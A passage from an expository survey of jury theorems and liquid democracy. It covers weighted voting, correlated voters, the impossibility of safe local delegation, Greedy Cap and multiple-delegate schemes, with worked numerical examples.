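These demands are modest. If the 10,001 voters delegated in equal shares to 101 people who were right three times in five, the group would lose no accuracy. The competence required of the delegates rises steeply with that of the electorate, though. If the voters had competence 0.55 instead of 0.51, the 101 delegates would need nearly 0.9 to match them. But the electorate's calculated chance of error would then be below one in 10²³, which reflects the assumption of independent errors more than anything about electorates, and the difference in accuracy between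 the two bodies would not matter in practice.

### How much weight an expert deserves

Instead of replacing a large group with a small one, a voting rule can keep everybody and give the better judges more votes. There is a best way to do this. Suppose that the two options, A and B, are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A vote for A from someone with competence $p$ multiplies the odds that A is correct by $p/(1-p)$, and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The group should therefore give each voter the weight

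$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and choose the option with the larger total. No other rule is right more often, provided that the errors are independent.

Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published this result in 1982, and Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman found it independently and published it in 1984. Electrical engineers already had the same formula. Grofman and colleagues point out that a person's weight depends only on his or her own competence, so it is the same in every group. The person's power also depends on how competent the other members are. In a group with competences 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best rule lets the third member decide alone. If the first member improves to 0.65, the best rule becomes an ordinary majority vote, and the third member loses power despite being as competent as before.

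The expert with competence 0.9 has a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.20, and each voter with competence 0.6 has a weight of ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the expert's vote should count about 5.4 times as much as an ordinary vote. That is enough to outvote four others combined, so the voters in the earlier five-voter example were right to delegate to the expert. With eight others, the expert should usually win. In *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989), a published exchange about Condorcet and Rousseau, Grofman and Feld say that six of the eight should be able to overrule the expert. By their own weights it takes seven, because the expert and the two remaining voters together count for about 7.4 ordinary votes.

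With one expert and 100 other voters, the best possible rule is a weighted vote, which makes the group right with probability 0.988. Direct voting gives 0.982, and four delegations to the expert give 0.987. When everybody delegates, the expert has 101 votes, whereas the best weights would give the expert only 5.4.

Another example from Estlund and colleagues has nine members, three with competence 0.9 and six with 0.6. Direct voting is right with probability 0.91, and the best weights raise this to 0.97. Under those weights, the six can overturn a two-to-one vote among the experts only if they are unanimous, so they add almost nothing to the group's accuracy. Delegation can get just as close to the optimum. If each expert receives two of the six votes, the experts decide by majority among themselves and are right with probability 0.972. If all six votes go to one expert, that expert decides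 alone and the group is right with probability 0.90, slightly less often than under direct voting, even though the voters have chosen equally competent delegates in both cases.

To use the best weights, a group needs to know each member's competence. The 1983 paper by Grofman and colleagues includes Feld's result that the group can estimate competence from past votes without knowing which answers were correct. If the majority is right with probability $P$, a member with competence $p$ agrees with the majority with probability $pP + (1-p)(1-P)$, ignoring the small effect of the member's own vote. This agreement rate exceeds one half by $(2P-1)(p-\tfrac12)$, so more competent members agree with the majority more often. The method works only if the majority is usually right and members' errors are independent, because a member who repeats the popular view would otherwise be rated as highly competent.

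Grofman and colleagues add that in large groups, the best weights seem to do little better than an ordinary majority. Delegation could therefore improve accuracy only slightly in a large group of independent, fairly competent voters, while bad weights can reduce it considerably.

### The error rate of a weighted vote

To see how uneven the weights can get before a large group becomes unreliable, suppose that $n$ people have votes and that casting voter $i$ carries $w_i$ of them, so the weights add up to $n$. Let $\tfrac12+d$ be the average competence of the casting voters, weighted by the votes they carry. The expected number of correct votes is then $n(\tfrac12+d)$. The group goes wrong only if the actual number is $n/2$ or less, which is at least $nd$ below the expected number.

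Hoeffding's inequality limits how often a sum of independent quantities falls that far short. Each casting voter contributes either 0 or $w_i$ correct votes, and for such quantities the inequality gives

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{2d^2n^2}{\sum w_i^2}\right).$$

In this formula, delegation to more competent people increases $d$, and delegation that concentrates votes increases $\sum w_i^2$, which is $n$ if everyone votes directly and $n^2$ if one person has all the votes. Doubling $d$ makes up for a fourfold increase in the sum of squares.

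If no weight is larger than $w$, the sum of squares is at most $wn$, and the bound becomes $\exp(-2d^2n/w)$. The next table compares this bound with the actual error rate for 10,000 votes and $d$ = 0.1. The actual rate is for the case where every casting voter has weight $w$ and competence 0.6, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Largest weight | Bound on the error rate | Actual error rate with equal weights |
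|---|---|---|
| 10 | e⁻²⁰, about 2 in a billion | about 1 in 10 billion |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.27 |

A largest weight of 10 is harmless in an electorate of 10,000, even though as few as 1,000 people may cast a vote. If the largest weight is 1,000, as few as ten people may cast a vote, and ten people with competence 0.6 are not very reliable.

A bound based only on the largest weight can overstate the risk of error. Suppose that one delegate carries 1,000 votes and the other 9,000 people vote for themselves, all with competence 0.6. If the delegate is wrong, about 5,400 of the others will still be right, more than the 5,000 needed. The error rate is practically zero, but the bound is still 0.82. A single delegate creates a substantial risk only when the others can no longer outvote the delegate's mistakes, that is, when $(n-w)p$ falls below $n/2$. In this example, that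 happens when the delegate carries more than about 1,667 votes, one sixth of the total.

### Voters who follow a leader

People can also copy someone's vote without formally delegating to them. In 1989, Philip Boland and colleagues studied a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability $a$ and otherwise votes independently with competence $p$. Grofman and colleagues had included a similar model by Owen in their 1983 paper, under the title "Think for Yourself, John".

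When the leader is right, copying only helps. When the leader is wrong, a follower votes correctly only if he does not copy and gets the answer right himself, which has probability $(1-a)p$. If this is above one half, a large majority will be right regardless of the leader. If it is below one half, the majority will be wrong whenever the leader is. The dividing line is therefore

$$a = 1-\frac{1}{2p},$$

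which Dietrich and Spiekermann report as the condition for a huge group to be certain of the right answer. For competence 0.6 it is one sixth. This is the same limit as for the single delegate above, because a leader whom one sixth of the voters copy has much the same effect as a delegate who holds one sixth of the votes.

In the 1983 paper's example, voters with competence 0.6 copy a leader of the same competence one time in five and otherwise decide for themselves. A large group of them is right only 60 per cent of the time, as often as the leader. The copying rate above which a large group does no better than its leader depends on the followers' competence, not the leader's. A better leader improves the group's accuracy only above that rate. With a leader of competence 0.9, a large group that copies too much is right 90 per cent of the time.

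Below the line, the group's accuracy tends to 1 as the group grows, but it may do so slowly. If 101 voters with competence 0.6 copy a similar leader one time in ten, the majority is right with probability about 0.90, compared with 0.979 if nobody copies, even though this amount of copying doesn't change the limit.

In the 1989 exchange, Estlund suggested that a faction might help if its members first settled their common position by majority vote, since each would then vote with the faction's higher competence. Grofman and Feld showed that this cannot beat direct voting if everyone is equally competent and better than chance, because equal weights are then already the best ones. The loss can be slight. If nine voters with competence 0.6 form three blocs of three, the group's accuracy falls by less than 0.02. The loss is larger when blocs form inside blocs, so that two people control a group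 of three, which controls a group of five, which controls all nine. Nesting blocs in this way leaves a group of any size no more accurate than a single average member. Chains of delegation can concentrate control similarly, although the voters then give it up knowingly.

Waldron argued that discussion is compatible with the independence the theorem requires. In his view, a voter who changes her mind because of someone's argument is still independent, but one who picks an option just because someone else did is not. He thought it harmless that citizens read the same newspapers and argue in the same coffee houses, because independence concerns how people use their competence when they vote, not how they acquired it. This is reasonable when discussion makes people better judges, but it overlooks the possibility that the newspapers are wrong, in which case their readers are likely to be wrong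 together.

### Correlated votes without a leader

Krishna Ladha, in 1992, did not assume a leader and described dependence by the correlations between pairs of voters. A short calculation shows why these matter. If all voters have competence $p$ and the average correlation between two voters is $\rho$, the variance of the share of correct votes is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

This is the variance that $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ independent voters would give. With a correlation of 0.05, which would be hard to notice between any two people, 10,001 voters are equivalent by this measure to about 20 independent ones, and adding more voters cannot raise that number above 20. If the correlation falls to zero as the group grows, so does the variance, and Chebyshev's inequality again shows that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1.

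Fading correlation is sufficient, but not necessary, for the majority to tend to certainty as the group grows. In the opinion-leader model, a copying rate of 0.1 gives any two followers a correlation of 0.01 whatever the group's size, yet the majority still tends to certainty. Peleg and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, sought the exact conditions for this result and gave necessary as well as sufficient ones for groups whose members may be both unequal and dependent.

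Marcus Pivato's 2017 theorems are more general still. They cover many voting rules besides majority voting, and they allow substantial correlation among voters as long as the average correlation becomes small in large populations. A social network can meet this requirement if most people influence only a few others. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the kinds of dependence that Pivato allows surprisingly strong, but they doubt that real groups ever become infallible, because some influences reach everybody.

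### Why independence and competence rarely hold together

Secret ballots stop one vote from causing another, but the votes are still not statistically independent, because voters share evidence, ways of thinking and circumstances. Jurors hear the same witnesses, and an overheated room may make them all judge badly. One juror's correct answer is a sign that the evidence was good, which makes the others more likely to be right too.

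One can try to preserve independence by considering only cases with the same shared influences, such as trials with exactly the same evidence. Jurors' errors may then be independent of one another. But some evidence is misleading. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, an innocent defendant happens to look exactly like the murderer on a security camera. Jurors who see that evidence will usually be wrong, and a larger jury will be even more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

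The two premises therefore require averaging over different sets of trials. Over all trials, jurors are plausibly right more often than wrong, but their errors are correlated. Given a particular body of evidence, their errors may be independent, but it is no longer plausible that jurors are always better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that the premises are rarely justified at the same time, and that huge groups appear certain to be right because the theorem assumes both anyway.

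They allow for one possible exception. If every new voter brings fresh evidence, as when many doctors each run a separate test on the same patient, a larger group does know more. But something about the patient could make all the tests unreliable. Political questions are further from this ideal, since most voters interpret a limited stock of public facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that all the available evidence together may fail to settle the question, in which case adding voters cannot settle it either.

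The two plausible premises, independence given the evidence and competence on average, do not together guarantee that a group is more accurate than a single voter. Suppose that voters are always right on the easiest 40 per cent of questions and each have a 0.4 chance of being right on the rest. A single voter is right 64 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 101 voters is almost always wrong on the hard questions, so it is right only 41 per cent of the time overall.

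Dietrich and Spiekermann's replacement theorem, which they first published in 2013, rules out such cases with a stronger premise that they call "tendency to competence". Competence may vary from question to question, but for any amount, it must be above one half by that amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. A competence of 0.7, for instance, must be at least as common as one of 0.3. Votes must be independent given the question and its shared circumstances, and all voters must be equally competent on any given question. It follows that larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, and that their accuracy tends to

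$$P(\text{competence above } \tfrac12) + \tfrac12\,P(\text{competence exactly } \tfrac12).$$

This is below 1 unless voters are better than chance on every question.

Suppose the shared evidence is sound four times in five and misleading one time in five. Each voter's competence is 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading, so overall competence is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The table compares these voters with others of competence 0.62 whose errors are fully independent.

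| Voters | Independent errors | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.677 | 0.670 |
| 11 | 0.796 | 0.753 |
| 101 | 0.993 | 0.800 |

The columns are almost the same for small groups. By 101 voters, the group with shared evidence has reached its maximum accuracy, because it is right exactly when the evidence is sound. The correlation between two of its members is only about 0.11.

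Tendency to competence may not be a safe assumption, since critics have questioned on empirical grounds whether voters are competent at all. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that systematic error is unstable, because people who discover that they are usually wrong can reverse their judgements. This argument works for a forecaster who regularly learns the results, but it is less convincing for voters who decide on a trade bill and never find out what would have happened without it.

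The theorem also keeps the assumption that voters are equally competent, so it does not cover delegation to experts. But shared evidence changes the case for delegation. Under Condorcet's premises, voters with competence 0.6 collectively became more accurate than an expert with competence 0.9 once the group had 33 people, including the expert. If the voters in the last table share their evidence, their accuracy never exceeds 0.8, however many there are. An expert who could recognise misleading evidence often enough to be right nine times in ten would be worth deferring to in a group of any size.

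## Delegation compared with direct voting: the models of 2015 to 2021

The jury theorems take the competence and weight of each casting voter as given. In liquid democracy, both depend on whom people choose as delegates. From 2015, economists and computer scientists built models that included those choices and compared the outcomes with those of direct voting. The earliest models judged a decision by its distance from what people wanted, so there was no correct answer to find. In their survey, Grossi and colleagues call such models preferential rather than epistemic.

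### Distance from what voters want

Green-Armytage's survey of proxy voting, published in a journal in 2015, also contains his own model. On each issue, a person's true position is a point on a line, such as the tax rate she would favour if she understood the tax system perfectly. Her understanding is imperfect, so her own vote differs from that position by a random error. Her expressive loss is the squared distance between her true position and the vote cast by her or her delegate. If she delegates, the delegate's error replaces hers, but the delegate may also have a different true position.

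Suppose a voter's errors average zero and have a variance of 4, so her expected loss from voting directly is 4. A better informed friend has a true position one unit from hers and makes errors with a variance of 1. Her expected loss from delegating to him is 1² + 1 = 2, so she delegates. People in the model know these quantities and choose the smaller expected loss, so the option to delegate cannot raise anyone's expected expressive loss.

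Green-Armytage adds that, on average, a voter also gains when her delegate passes the vote on, because the delegate does this only to reduce his own loss. In a particular case, however, she can lose. Suppose the friend delegates to a specialist who makes no errors and whose position is 0.9 from the friend's. The friend's loss falls from 1 to 0.81 whichever side of him the specialist is on, so he has no reason to prefer one side. If the specialist is on the far side of the friend from the voter, her loss rises from 2 to 1.9² = 3.61. If the specialist is on the near side, it falls to 0.1² = 0.01. The average of the two is 1.81, slightly below the original 2.

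For the group as a whole, Green-Armytage defined systematic loss as the squared distance between the median vote and the median that fully informed people would produce. In a large electorate whose errors are unrelated and average zero, he expected direct voting to have almost no systematic loss, however badly individuals vote, so delegation would have almost nothing to improve. Delegation can help if people's errors lean the same way, for example because one side has spent far more on advertising. It can also create a bias if many voters think certain candidates are further left than they are, because those voters will choose delegates who are too far right. He made these arguments informally, without proving a theorem, and did not work out what happens when thousands of followers inherit one delegate's mistake.

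Cohensius, Manor and colleagues (2016), in *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes*, studied a large population in which only a few people, picked at random, are available to vote. The rest either stay out or give their votes to the available person whose position is nearest to theirs. They judged each method by how close its result came to what the whole population would have chosen.

If the group adopts the median position, delegation never does worse than a vote among the available people alone. Everyone to the right of the population's median follows either the available person closest to that median or someone further right, and the same holds on the left, so the closest person's position becomes the outcome. For example, suppose positions are spread evenly from 0 to 10, so the median is 5, and the available voters are at 1, 2 and 6. Without delegation, the outcome is 2. With delegation, the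 person at 6 receives the votes of everyone above 4, or 60 per cent of the population, and the outcome is 6. For symmetric distributions, Cohensius and colleagues proved that with $n$ available voters, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^2$ with delegation, compared with $1/n$ without it.

If the group adopts the average position, delegation can do worse than direct voting in some cases. For example, if positions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the available voters are at ¼, ¼ and 1, their plain average is ½, the same as the population's. With delegation, the two voters at ¼ together hold five eighths of the votes, and the outcome moves to 17/32. Over many random samples from such a population, though, delegation reduces the average error.

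Cohensius and colleagues also considered a population that votes on many yes-or-no issues, which is closer to Condorcet's problem. Each person disagrees with the majority at some personal rate, which can also be read as an error rate if the issues have correct answers. With enough issues, the nearest available voter to nearly everyone whose rate is below one half is the one with the lowest rate, which results in a "dictatorship of the best expert". If error rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.66, the best of five available voters is wrong on about 11 per cent of issues and a majority of the five on about 20 per cent. With 101 available voters, the best is wrong on 0.65 per cent and the majority on 0.02 per cent.

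### A network of voters with competences

In *Liquid Democracy: An Algorithmic Perspective* (2018; journal version 2021), Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia were the first to ask whether any way of delegating is always at least as likely as direct voting to find the correct answer, and sometimes more likely. Their example of a question with a correct answer is a country's choice between two economic policies, if everyone agrees to judge them by national income in ten years.

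The model works as follows:

- Voters belong to a social network, with an arrow from one voter to another if the first knows of the second. The people a voter knows of are that voter's neighbours.
- Voter $i$ has competence $p_i$, and casting voters make their errors independently.
- Voter $i$ approves a neighbour $j$ if $p_j > p_i + \alpha$, where α is a fixed margin. Voters delegate only to neighbours they approve.
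- A delegation mechanism gives each voter a probability of delegating to each approved neighbour and a probability of voting in person.
- After a random draw from these probabilities, each vote follows its chain to a casting voter, and the weighted majority decides.

In the journal version's example, the margin α is 0.15. Alice, with competence 0.6, approves Bob (0.8) and Carla (0.9). She does not approve Dean (0.5) or Evelyn (0.7), who is more competent than Alice but by less than the margin. Because every delegation goes to someone more competent, loops cannot form.

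The model favors delegation, since voters in it delegate only to people more competent than themselves. Kahng and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that their main result is negative. Since delegation cannot be made safe even when every delegation goes to a more competent voter, the failure does not depend on voters misjudging competence.

A mechanism is local if each voter's probabilities depend only on who the voter's neighbours are and which of them the voter approves. "Delegate to a random approved neighbour" is local, and so is "delegate only if you approve fewer than half of your neighbours". "Delegate to your most competent neighbour" is not local, because the voter knows only which neighbours they approve, not how competent each one is. "Delegate to someone who will vote in person" is not local either, because it requires knowing whether the neighbour will delegate.

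Kahng and colleagues set two requirements for a mechanism's gain over direct voting. In both, an electorate means a network together with its voters' competences:

- **Positive gain:** there are a γ > 0 and a size $n_0$ such that for every $n \ge n_0$ there is an electorate of $n$ voters with gain at least γ.
- **Do no harm:** for every ε > 0 there is a size $n_1$ such that for every electorate of at least $n_1$ voters the gain is at least −ε.

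Both requirements are weak because of the order of "for every" and "there is". For positive gain, one favourable electorate of each large size is enough, and the mechanism may lose or break even in all the others. No mechanism could achieve a gain of γ in every electorate, because direct voting is sometimes almost certain to be right already. But the definition fixes γ before $n$, so an advantage that shrinks toward zero as electorates grow does not count.

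The do-no-harm condition fixes the tolerance ε before the minimum size $n_1$, so a stricter tolerance may require a larger minimum size. A mechanism could lower accuracy by ten percentage points in every electorate of under a million people and still meet the condition, provided that its losses shrink toward zero as electorates grow beyond that size. If the order were reversed, a single minimum size would have to work for every tolerance, and above that size the mechanism could never be less accurate than direct voting. The condition is still demanding in that it covers every electorate above the minimum size, whatever its network and mix of competences.

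### The star

In the simplest example of delegation failing, the voters form a star in which each leaf knows only the voter at the centre. The centre has competence 4/5, the leaves have competence 2/3, and α is 1/10, so every leaf approves the centre. If all the leaves delegate, the centre decides alone, and the group is right with probability 4/5 however large it is.

With three voters, direct voting is also right with probability exactly 0.8. This probability rises to 0.896 with 11 voters and 0.9998 with 101. By Condorcet's theorem, it approaches 1 as the number of voters grows, so the gain from delegation approaches 0.8 − 1 = −1/5. Delegating whenever one can therefore violates the "do no harm" condition.

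This is again the problem of one expert among many. Kahng and colleagues proved that no local rule can avoid it, including one that tells voters who approve only one neighbour to keep their votes.

### Why no local mechanism is safe

By the theorem, no local mechanism satisfies both positive gain and do no harm, for any margin α. The proof starts with an arbitrary local mechanism that has positive gain. In some electorate it does better than direct voting, so at least one voter there must delegate with some probability ρ above zero. If this voter has $m$ neighbours and approves $k$ of them, then because the mechanism is local, any other voter with the same $m$ and $k$ also delegates with probability ρ, whatever the rest of the network looks like.

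The next step is to build a new electorate from copies of that neighbourhood. This electorate has $k$ centres, each with competence $p$, and a very large number of leaves whose competence is lower than $p$ by more than α. Each leaf knows all $k$ centres and $m-k$ other leaves. A leaf approves the centres but not the other leaves, who are no more competent than it is, so it delegates to one of the centres with probability ρ.

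If ρ is small, most leaves keep their votes and might still outvote the centres. The construction therefore includes many isolated voters, who know nobody and vote in person, and whose competence makes the vote close. Under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes exceeds half by enough that chance will almost never reverse the result, but by less than the number of correct votes that the delegating leaves would have cast. If these leaves delegate and all the centres are wrong, those correct votes are lost and the group almost certainly decides wrongly.

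All $k$ centres are wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. Since direct voting is almost always right in this electorate, the loss from delegation is at least about

$$(1-p)^k.$$

The mechanism determines $k$, which does not change as the electorate grows, so the loss does not shrink to zero and the mechanism violates the "do no harm" property.

For example, suppose that under some mechanism a voter who approves two neighbours delegates with probability only 0.2. The electorate has a million voters: two centres with competence 0.7, 40,000 leaves with competence 0.5 and about 960,000 isolated voters with competence 0.502. Under direct voting, the expected number of correct votes is about 501,920. Chance typically moves the total by about 500, so the group is wrong in fewer than one in 10,000 elections.

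With delegation, about 8,000 leaves give their votes to the centres, and about 4,000 of these leaves would have voted correctly themselves. The remaining voters cast about 497,920 correct votes, 2,080 too few. If at least one centre is right, that centre's votes, about 4,000, make up the difference. If both are wrong, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09, the group is wrong too. Delegation has moved fewer than one vote in a hundred, always to a more competent person, but has raised the probability of error from under 0.0001 to 0.09.

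So few votes are enough because the number of correct votes varies by chance only by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$. In a close vote, delegates who together hold a few times $\sqrt{n}$ votes can therefore decide the result. In the general proof, the share of voters who are delegating leaves tends to zero as the electorate grows.

The size of the loss depends on $k$. In the version that Kahng and colleagues wrote out, the centres have competence 0.75 when α is close to zero. The loss then approaches 0.25 for a mechanism with $k = 1$, but only a negligible one in a million or so for $k = 10$. But the argument also works with less competent centres. If α is 0.1, the leaves can have competence 0.1 and the centres 0.25, and ten such centres are all wrong with probability 0.056.

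### Which assumptions matter

Locality matters because a voter at a leaf doesn't know that thousands of others are delegating to the same centres, or how many people are voting. If voters could insist on more approved neighbours in larger electorates, $k$ would grow and $(1-p)^k$ would shrink towards zero, so this proof would fail. Being able to rank their neighbours by competence would not help voters at the leaves because, as the journal version points out, the centres are equally competent.

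The theorem depends just as much on the "do no harm" condition applying to every electorate. In the example with a million voters, the isolated voters had competence 0.502. If their competence were 0.51, the group would be right whatever the centres did. Direct voting would almost always be wrong at 0.49, so delegation could not do harm. The loss appears only when competence falls in a narrow band between these values, on a network designed to produce it. Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, describe the theorem as a result about unrestricted networks and cite later positive results for narrower classes, such as networks in which everyone knows everyone.

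Kahng and colleagues left open how well delegation does on average when the network and the voters' competences are random. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (2021) studies random delegation, and presents their theorem as a case in which concentrated power reverses the benefits of delegation.

Direct voting approaches certainty in the star only because the leaves' errors are independent. If the leaves shared evidence that was misleading one time in five, as in the last example of the previous section, direct voting could never be right more than 80 per cent of the time. Delegating to a centre with competence 4/5 would then not make the group less accurate.

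### Greedy Cap

A mechanism that is not local can prevent votes from piling up. Kahng and colleagues designed one called Greedy Cap, in which a central coordinator knows who approves whom and sets a maximum weight $C$:

1. Find the voter whom the largest number of remaining voters approve.
2. Let those who approve this voter delegate to him or her, up to a limit of $C-1$ people.
3. Set aside the delegate and everyone who has just delegated, and repeat with the remaining voters until nobody is left.

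The 2018 listing of the algorithm has a slip in the second step, where it collects the people whom the delegate approves. The journal version corrects this.

Under Greedy Cap, nobody who receives votes passes them on, so it is proxy voting with centrally assigned proxies. In the star with 101 voters and a cap of 3, two leaves delegate to the centre and the other 98 vote directly. The loss falls from 0.2 to less than 0.0001.

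Delegation under a cap can also help greatly. Suppose the electorate consists of pairs, each with one voter of competence 0.7 and one of competence 0.3. The weaker voter knows only their partner. Direct voting is no better than a coin toss, because the two groups cancel out. With a cap of 2, every weaker voter delegates to their partner, and the group's accuracy tends to 1 as the number of pairs grows.

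A cap alone does not guarantee safety. In an electorate of $2k+1$ people, let $k$ voters always be right and $k-1$ always be wrong. The remaining two have competences 1/3 and 2/3, and the only arrow in the network goes from the weaker of them to the stronger. The correct side already has $k$ votes and needs one more. Under direct voting it gets one unless both uncertain voters are wrong, so the group is right with probability

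$$1 - \tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac13 = \tfrac79.$$

Under Greedy Cap, the weaker voter delegates to the stronger, who then decides alone and is right with probability 2/3. This is 1/9 lower than under direct voting, because the group now has one chance instead of two to get the vote it needs. The loss is the same in an electorate of any size, even though only one vote has moved and it went to someone twice as competent.

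This example works because everyone else votes with complete certainty. Kahng and colleagues ruled it out by assuming that all competences lie between β and 1 − β for some fixed β above zero. On that assumption, they proved that Greedy Cap satisfies both positive gain and do no harm if the cap grows without limit but more slowly than

$$\sqrt{\log n}.$$

The proof that it does no harm divides electorates by how close direct voting would be. In the first case, the expected number of correct votes under direct voting differs from $n/2$ by more than $n/\log n$. If it is below half, direct voting is almost certainly wrong, so delegation can hardly make the group less accurate. If it is above half, delegation can only raise the expected number of correct votes. The cap limits random variation in that number to order $\sqrt{nC}$, which is much smaller than $n/\log n$, so the group is still almost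 certain to be right.

In a closer vote, each delegation adds at least α to the expected number of correct votes, so if many people delegate, the expected number rises well above half and the group is almost certain to be right. If few people delegate, the group is about as accurate as before, because the expected number of correct votes does not fall and delegation hardly changes how much the number of correct votes varies by chance. "Many" means more than $n/g$, where $g$ must grow faster than $C^2$ but more slowly than $\log n$, which is possible only if $C$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{\log n}$.

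The assumption about β is needed when few people delegate. If everyone is at least somewhat unpredictable, the total varies by chance by an amount of order $\sqrt{n}$ even under direct voting, and a few delegations change that variation little. In the counterexample only two voters were unpredictable, so a single delegation changed the odds.

The square root of the natural logarithm of $n$ is about 3.7 for a million voters and 4.3 for a hundred million, so the permitted cap grows slowly. Because the theorem's guarantee is asymptotic, it does not establish that a cap of 3 is safe for a million voters. The logarithm comes from the threshold that the proof uses to separate close votes from clear ones. Changing that threshold, with the other steps unchanged, would allow any cap that grows more slowly than the fifth root of $n$, which is about 16 for a million voters. Even that is small compared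 with the weights that the error bound for weighted votes permits when average competence is safely above one half, because Greedy Cap must also be safe when the vote is nearly tied.

To use Greedy Cap, someone would have to know which voters are more competent than which others, and overrule people whose chosen delegate already has the maximum number of votes. Kahng and colleagues expect the positive result to hold despite some mistakes about competence, as long as delegation raises the average competence by a constant amount. They think this condition is realistic, but they don't prove the extension or give evidence that people would meet the condition. They also see no simple way to extend the model to three or more options, because that would require modeling how voters misperceive a whole ranking and choosing among many possible counting rules.

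### Naming more than one delegate

There is also a practical objection to caps, which Behrens and the other LiquidFeedback developers had raised. If a cap stops people from delegating to a popular delegate, they can still ask how he is voting and copy his ballot. He then has as much influence as he would without the cap, but the official record no longer shows it.

Paul Gölz joined Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia to look for a voluntary alternative, partly because a few members of the German Pirate Party had acquired enormous voting weight. Their paper, *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), proposed that people who trust several delegates should name them all. A central algorithm then picks one for each person, keeping the largest weight as small as possible. The model includes neither a correct answer nor voters' competences, so it also applies to matters of preference.

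Finding the best assignment is hard in the worst case. Even if nobody names more than two delegates, it is NP-hard to guarantee a largest weight within a factor of $\tfrac12\log_2 v$ of the minimum, where $v$ is the number of casting voters. An efficient method for this would also solve many other problems that have no known efficient method. With 1,000 casting voters, the factor is about 5. An efficient algorithm already developed for a similar network-flow problem guarantees a factor of $1+\ln v$, or about 8. In simulations, ordinary optimisation software found the exact minimum for electorates as large as any that had used liquid democracy.

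To estimate how much a second name helps, Gölz and colleagues imagined people joining one at a time. Each newcomer delegates with probability $d$ and otherwise votes in person. Those who delegate choose at random among the people already there. If they name only one delegate, the expected weight of the first person, $S_t$, follows a simple rule. When $t$ people have joined, the next one delegates with probability $d$, and the chance that the chosen delegate's chain leads to the first person is $S_t/t$. Therefore

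$$S_{t+1} = \left(1+\frac{d}{t}\right)S_t,$$

which grows in proportion to $t^d$. If half of the newcomers delegate, the first person can expect about 113 votes when 10,000 people have joined and about 1,130 when a million have. Nobody prefers early members in this model. They collect more votes because a person with many followers, direct or indirect, is at the end of more chains that a newcomer might join. A weight of order $\sqrt{t}$ is also about what it takes to decide a close vote.

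If each delegating newcomer names two people, a simple algorithm can follow both chains and choose the one that ends at the casting voter with less weight. The largest weight is then, with high probability,

$$\log_2 \ln t$$

plus an amount that stays bounded as $t$ grows. Going from 10,000 people to a million raises this expression by about 0.6, while with a single name the first person's expected weight goes up tenfold. Computer scientists know the effect as the power of two choices. If one throws $n$ balls into $n$ bins at random, the fullest bin gets far more balls than it would if each ball went into the emptier of two random bins. The comparison between the two weights is essential. If the algorithm picked one of the two names by tossing a coin, the weights would be the same as if people had named only one delegate.

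Real voters do not choose delegates uniformly at random, so Gölz and colleagues also simulated 5,000 newcomers who prefer people who already have many delegations. When the chance of choosing someone was proportional to one plus the number of delegations that person had received directly, a second name helped almost as much as before, and a third added little. When the chance rose with the square of that number, the advantage vanished, because 99 per cent of those delegating named the same person twice and nearly all the votes went to one voter. Gölz and colleagues consider such concentration unrealistic, but they knew of no records of real votes in which people had named several delegates.

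Because the algorithm selects by weight alone, it may pass over the more competent of the two people a voter has named. Lowering the largest weight improves the group's accuracy only if the benefit exceeds the harm from any lost competence. In the star, the method would change nothing because each leaf knows only one person to name.

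## Mistaken delegation, hard optimisation and strategic voters, 2019 to 2023

Kahng and colleagues' model favours delegation because nobody in it delegates to a less competent person. Caragiannis and Micha (2019), in *A Contribution to the Critique of Liquid Democracy*, objected that real voters would sometimes do this, and that a group can be better off when they do.

### Voters who are usually wrong

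Caragiannis and Micha interpret a voter with competence 0.1, who picks the wrong option nine times in ten, as being 90 per cent confident in the wrong answer. Such a voter would think a neighbour with competence 0.7 badly misinformed, so he is unlikely to delegate to her. They therefore changed the condition for delegating so that voters with competence above one half may delegate only to someone more competent by the margin α, and voters below one half only to someone *less* competent by that margin. People then delegate to someone who shares their leaning and seems surer of it.

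Under this condition, every local mechanism can do badly. The proof uses one potential delegate, many followers who know only the delegate, and partisans who know nobody and always vote the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 followers with competence 0.5, a delegate with competence 0.6 and 1,000 partisans, so the correct side needs 1,001 votes. The probability of a correct decision depends on how the partisans vote:

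| Partisans | Nobody delegates | All followers delegate | Each follower delegates with probability ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 wrong | 0.000 | 0.600 | 0.000 |
| 551 right, 449 wrong | 0.999 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

If all the partisans are wrong, the group can be right only if all 1,001 other votes are right, and the only realistic way to achieve that is to let one person cast them all. Even if 99 followers in 100 delegate, the ten or so who vote directly will almost always include someone who is wrong. If 551 partisans are right, the group needs only 450 more correct votes. The followers would supply about 500 by voting directly, and delegation gives up that margin of safety.

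A follower cannot tell these electorates apart, so a local mechanism must treat them alike. Caragiannis and Micha proved that for any local mechanism, there is an electorate of this kind where it falls short of the better extreme (no delegation or full delegation) by almost ½ − α or more. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* describes the result as local mechanisms performing much worse than either direct democracy or dictatorship. That wording could suggest that a mechanism loses to both on the same electorate, which the theorem does not imply. In the table, delegating half the time does as badly as the worse extreme, but no worse.

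Unlike the earlier example with a million voters, this one doesn't depend on finely tuned numbers of partisans. The bottom row stays much the same with anywhere from 551 to about 710 of them on the correct side.

### When a less competent delegate is better

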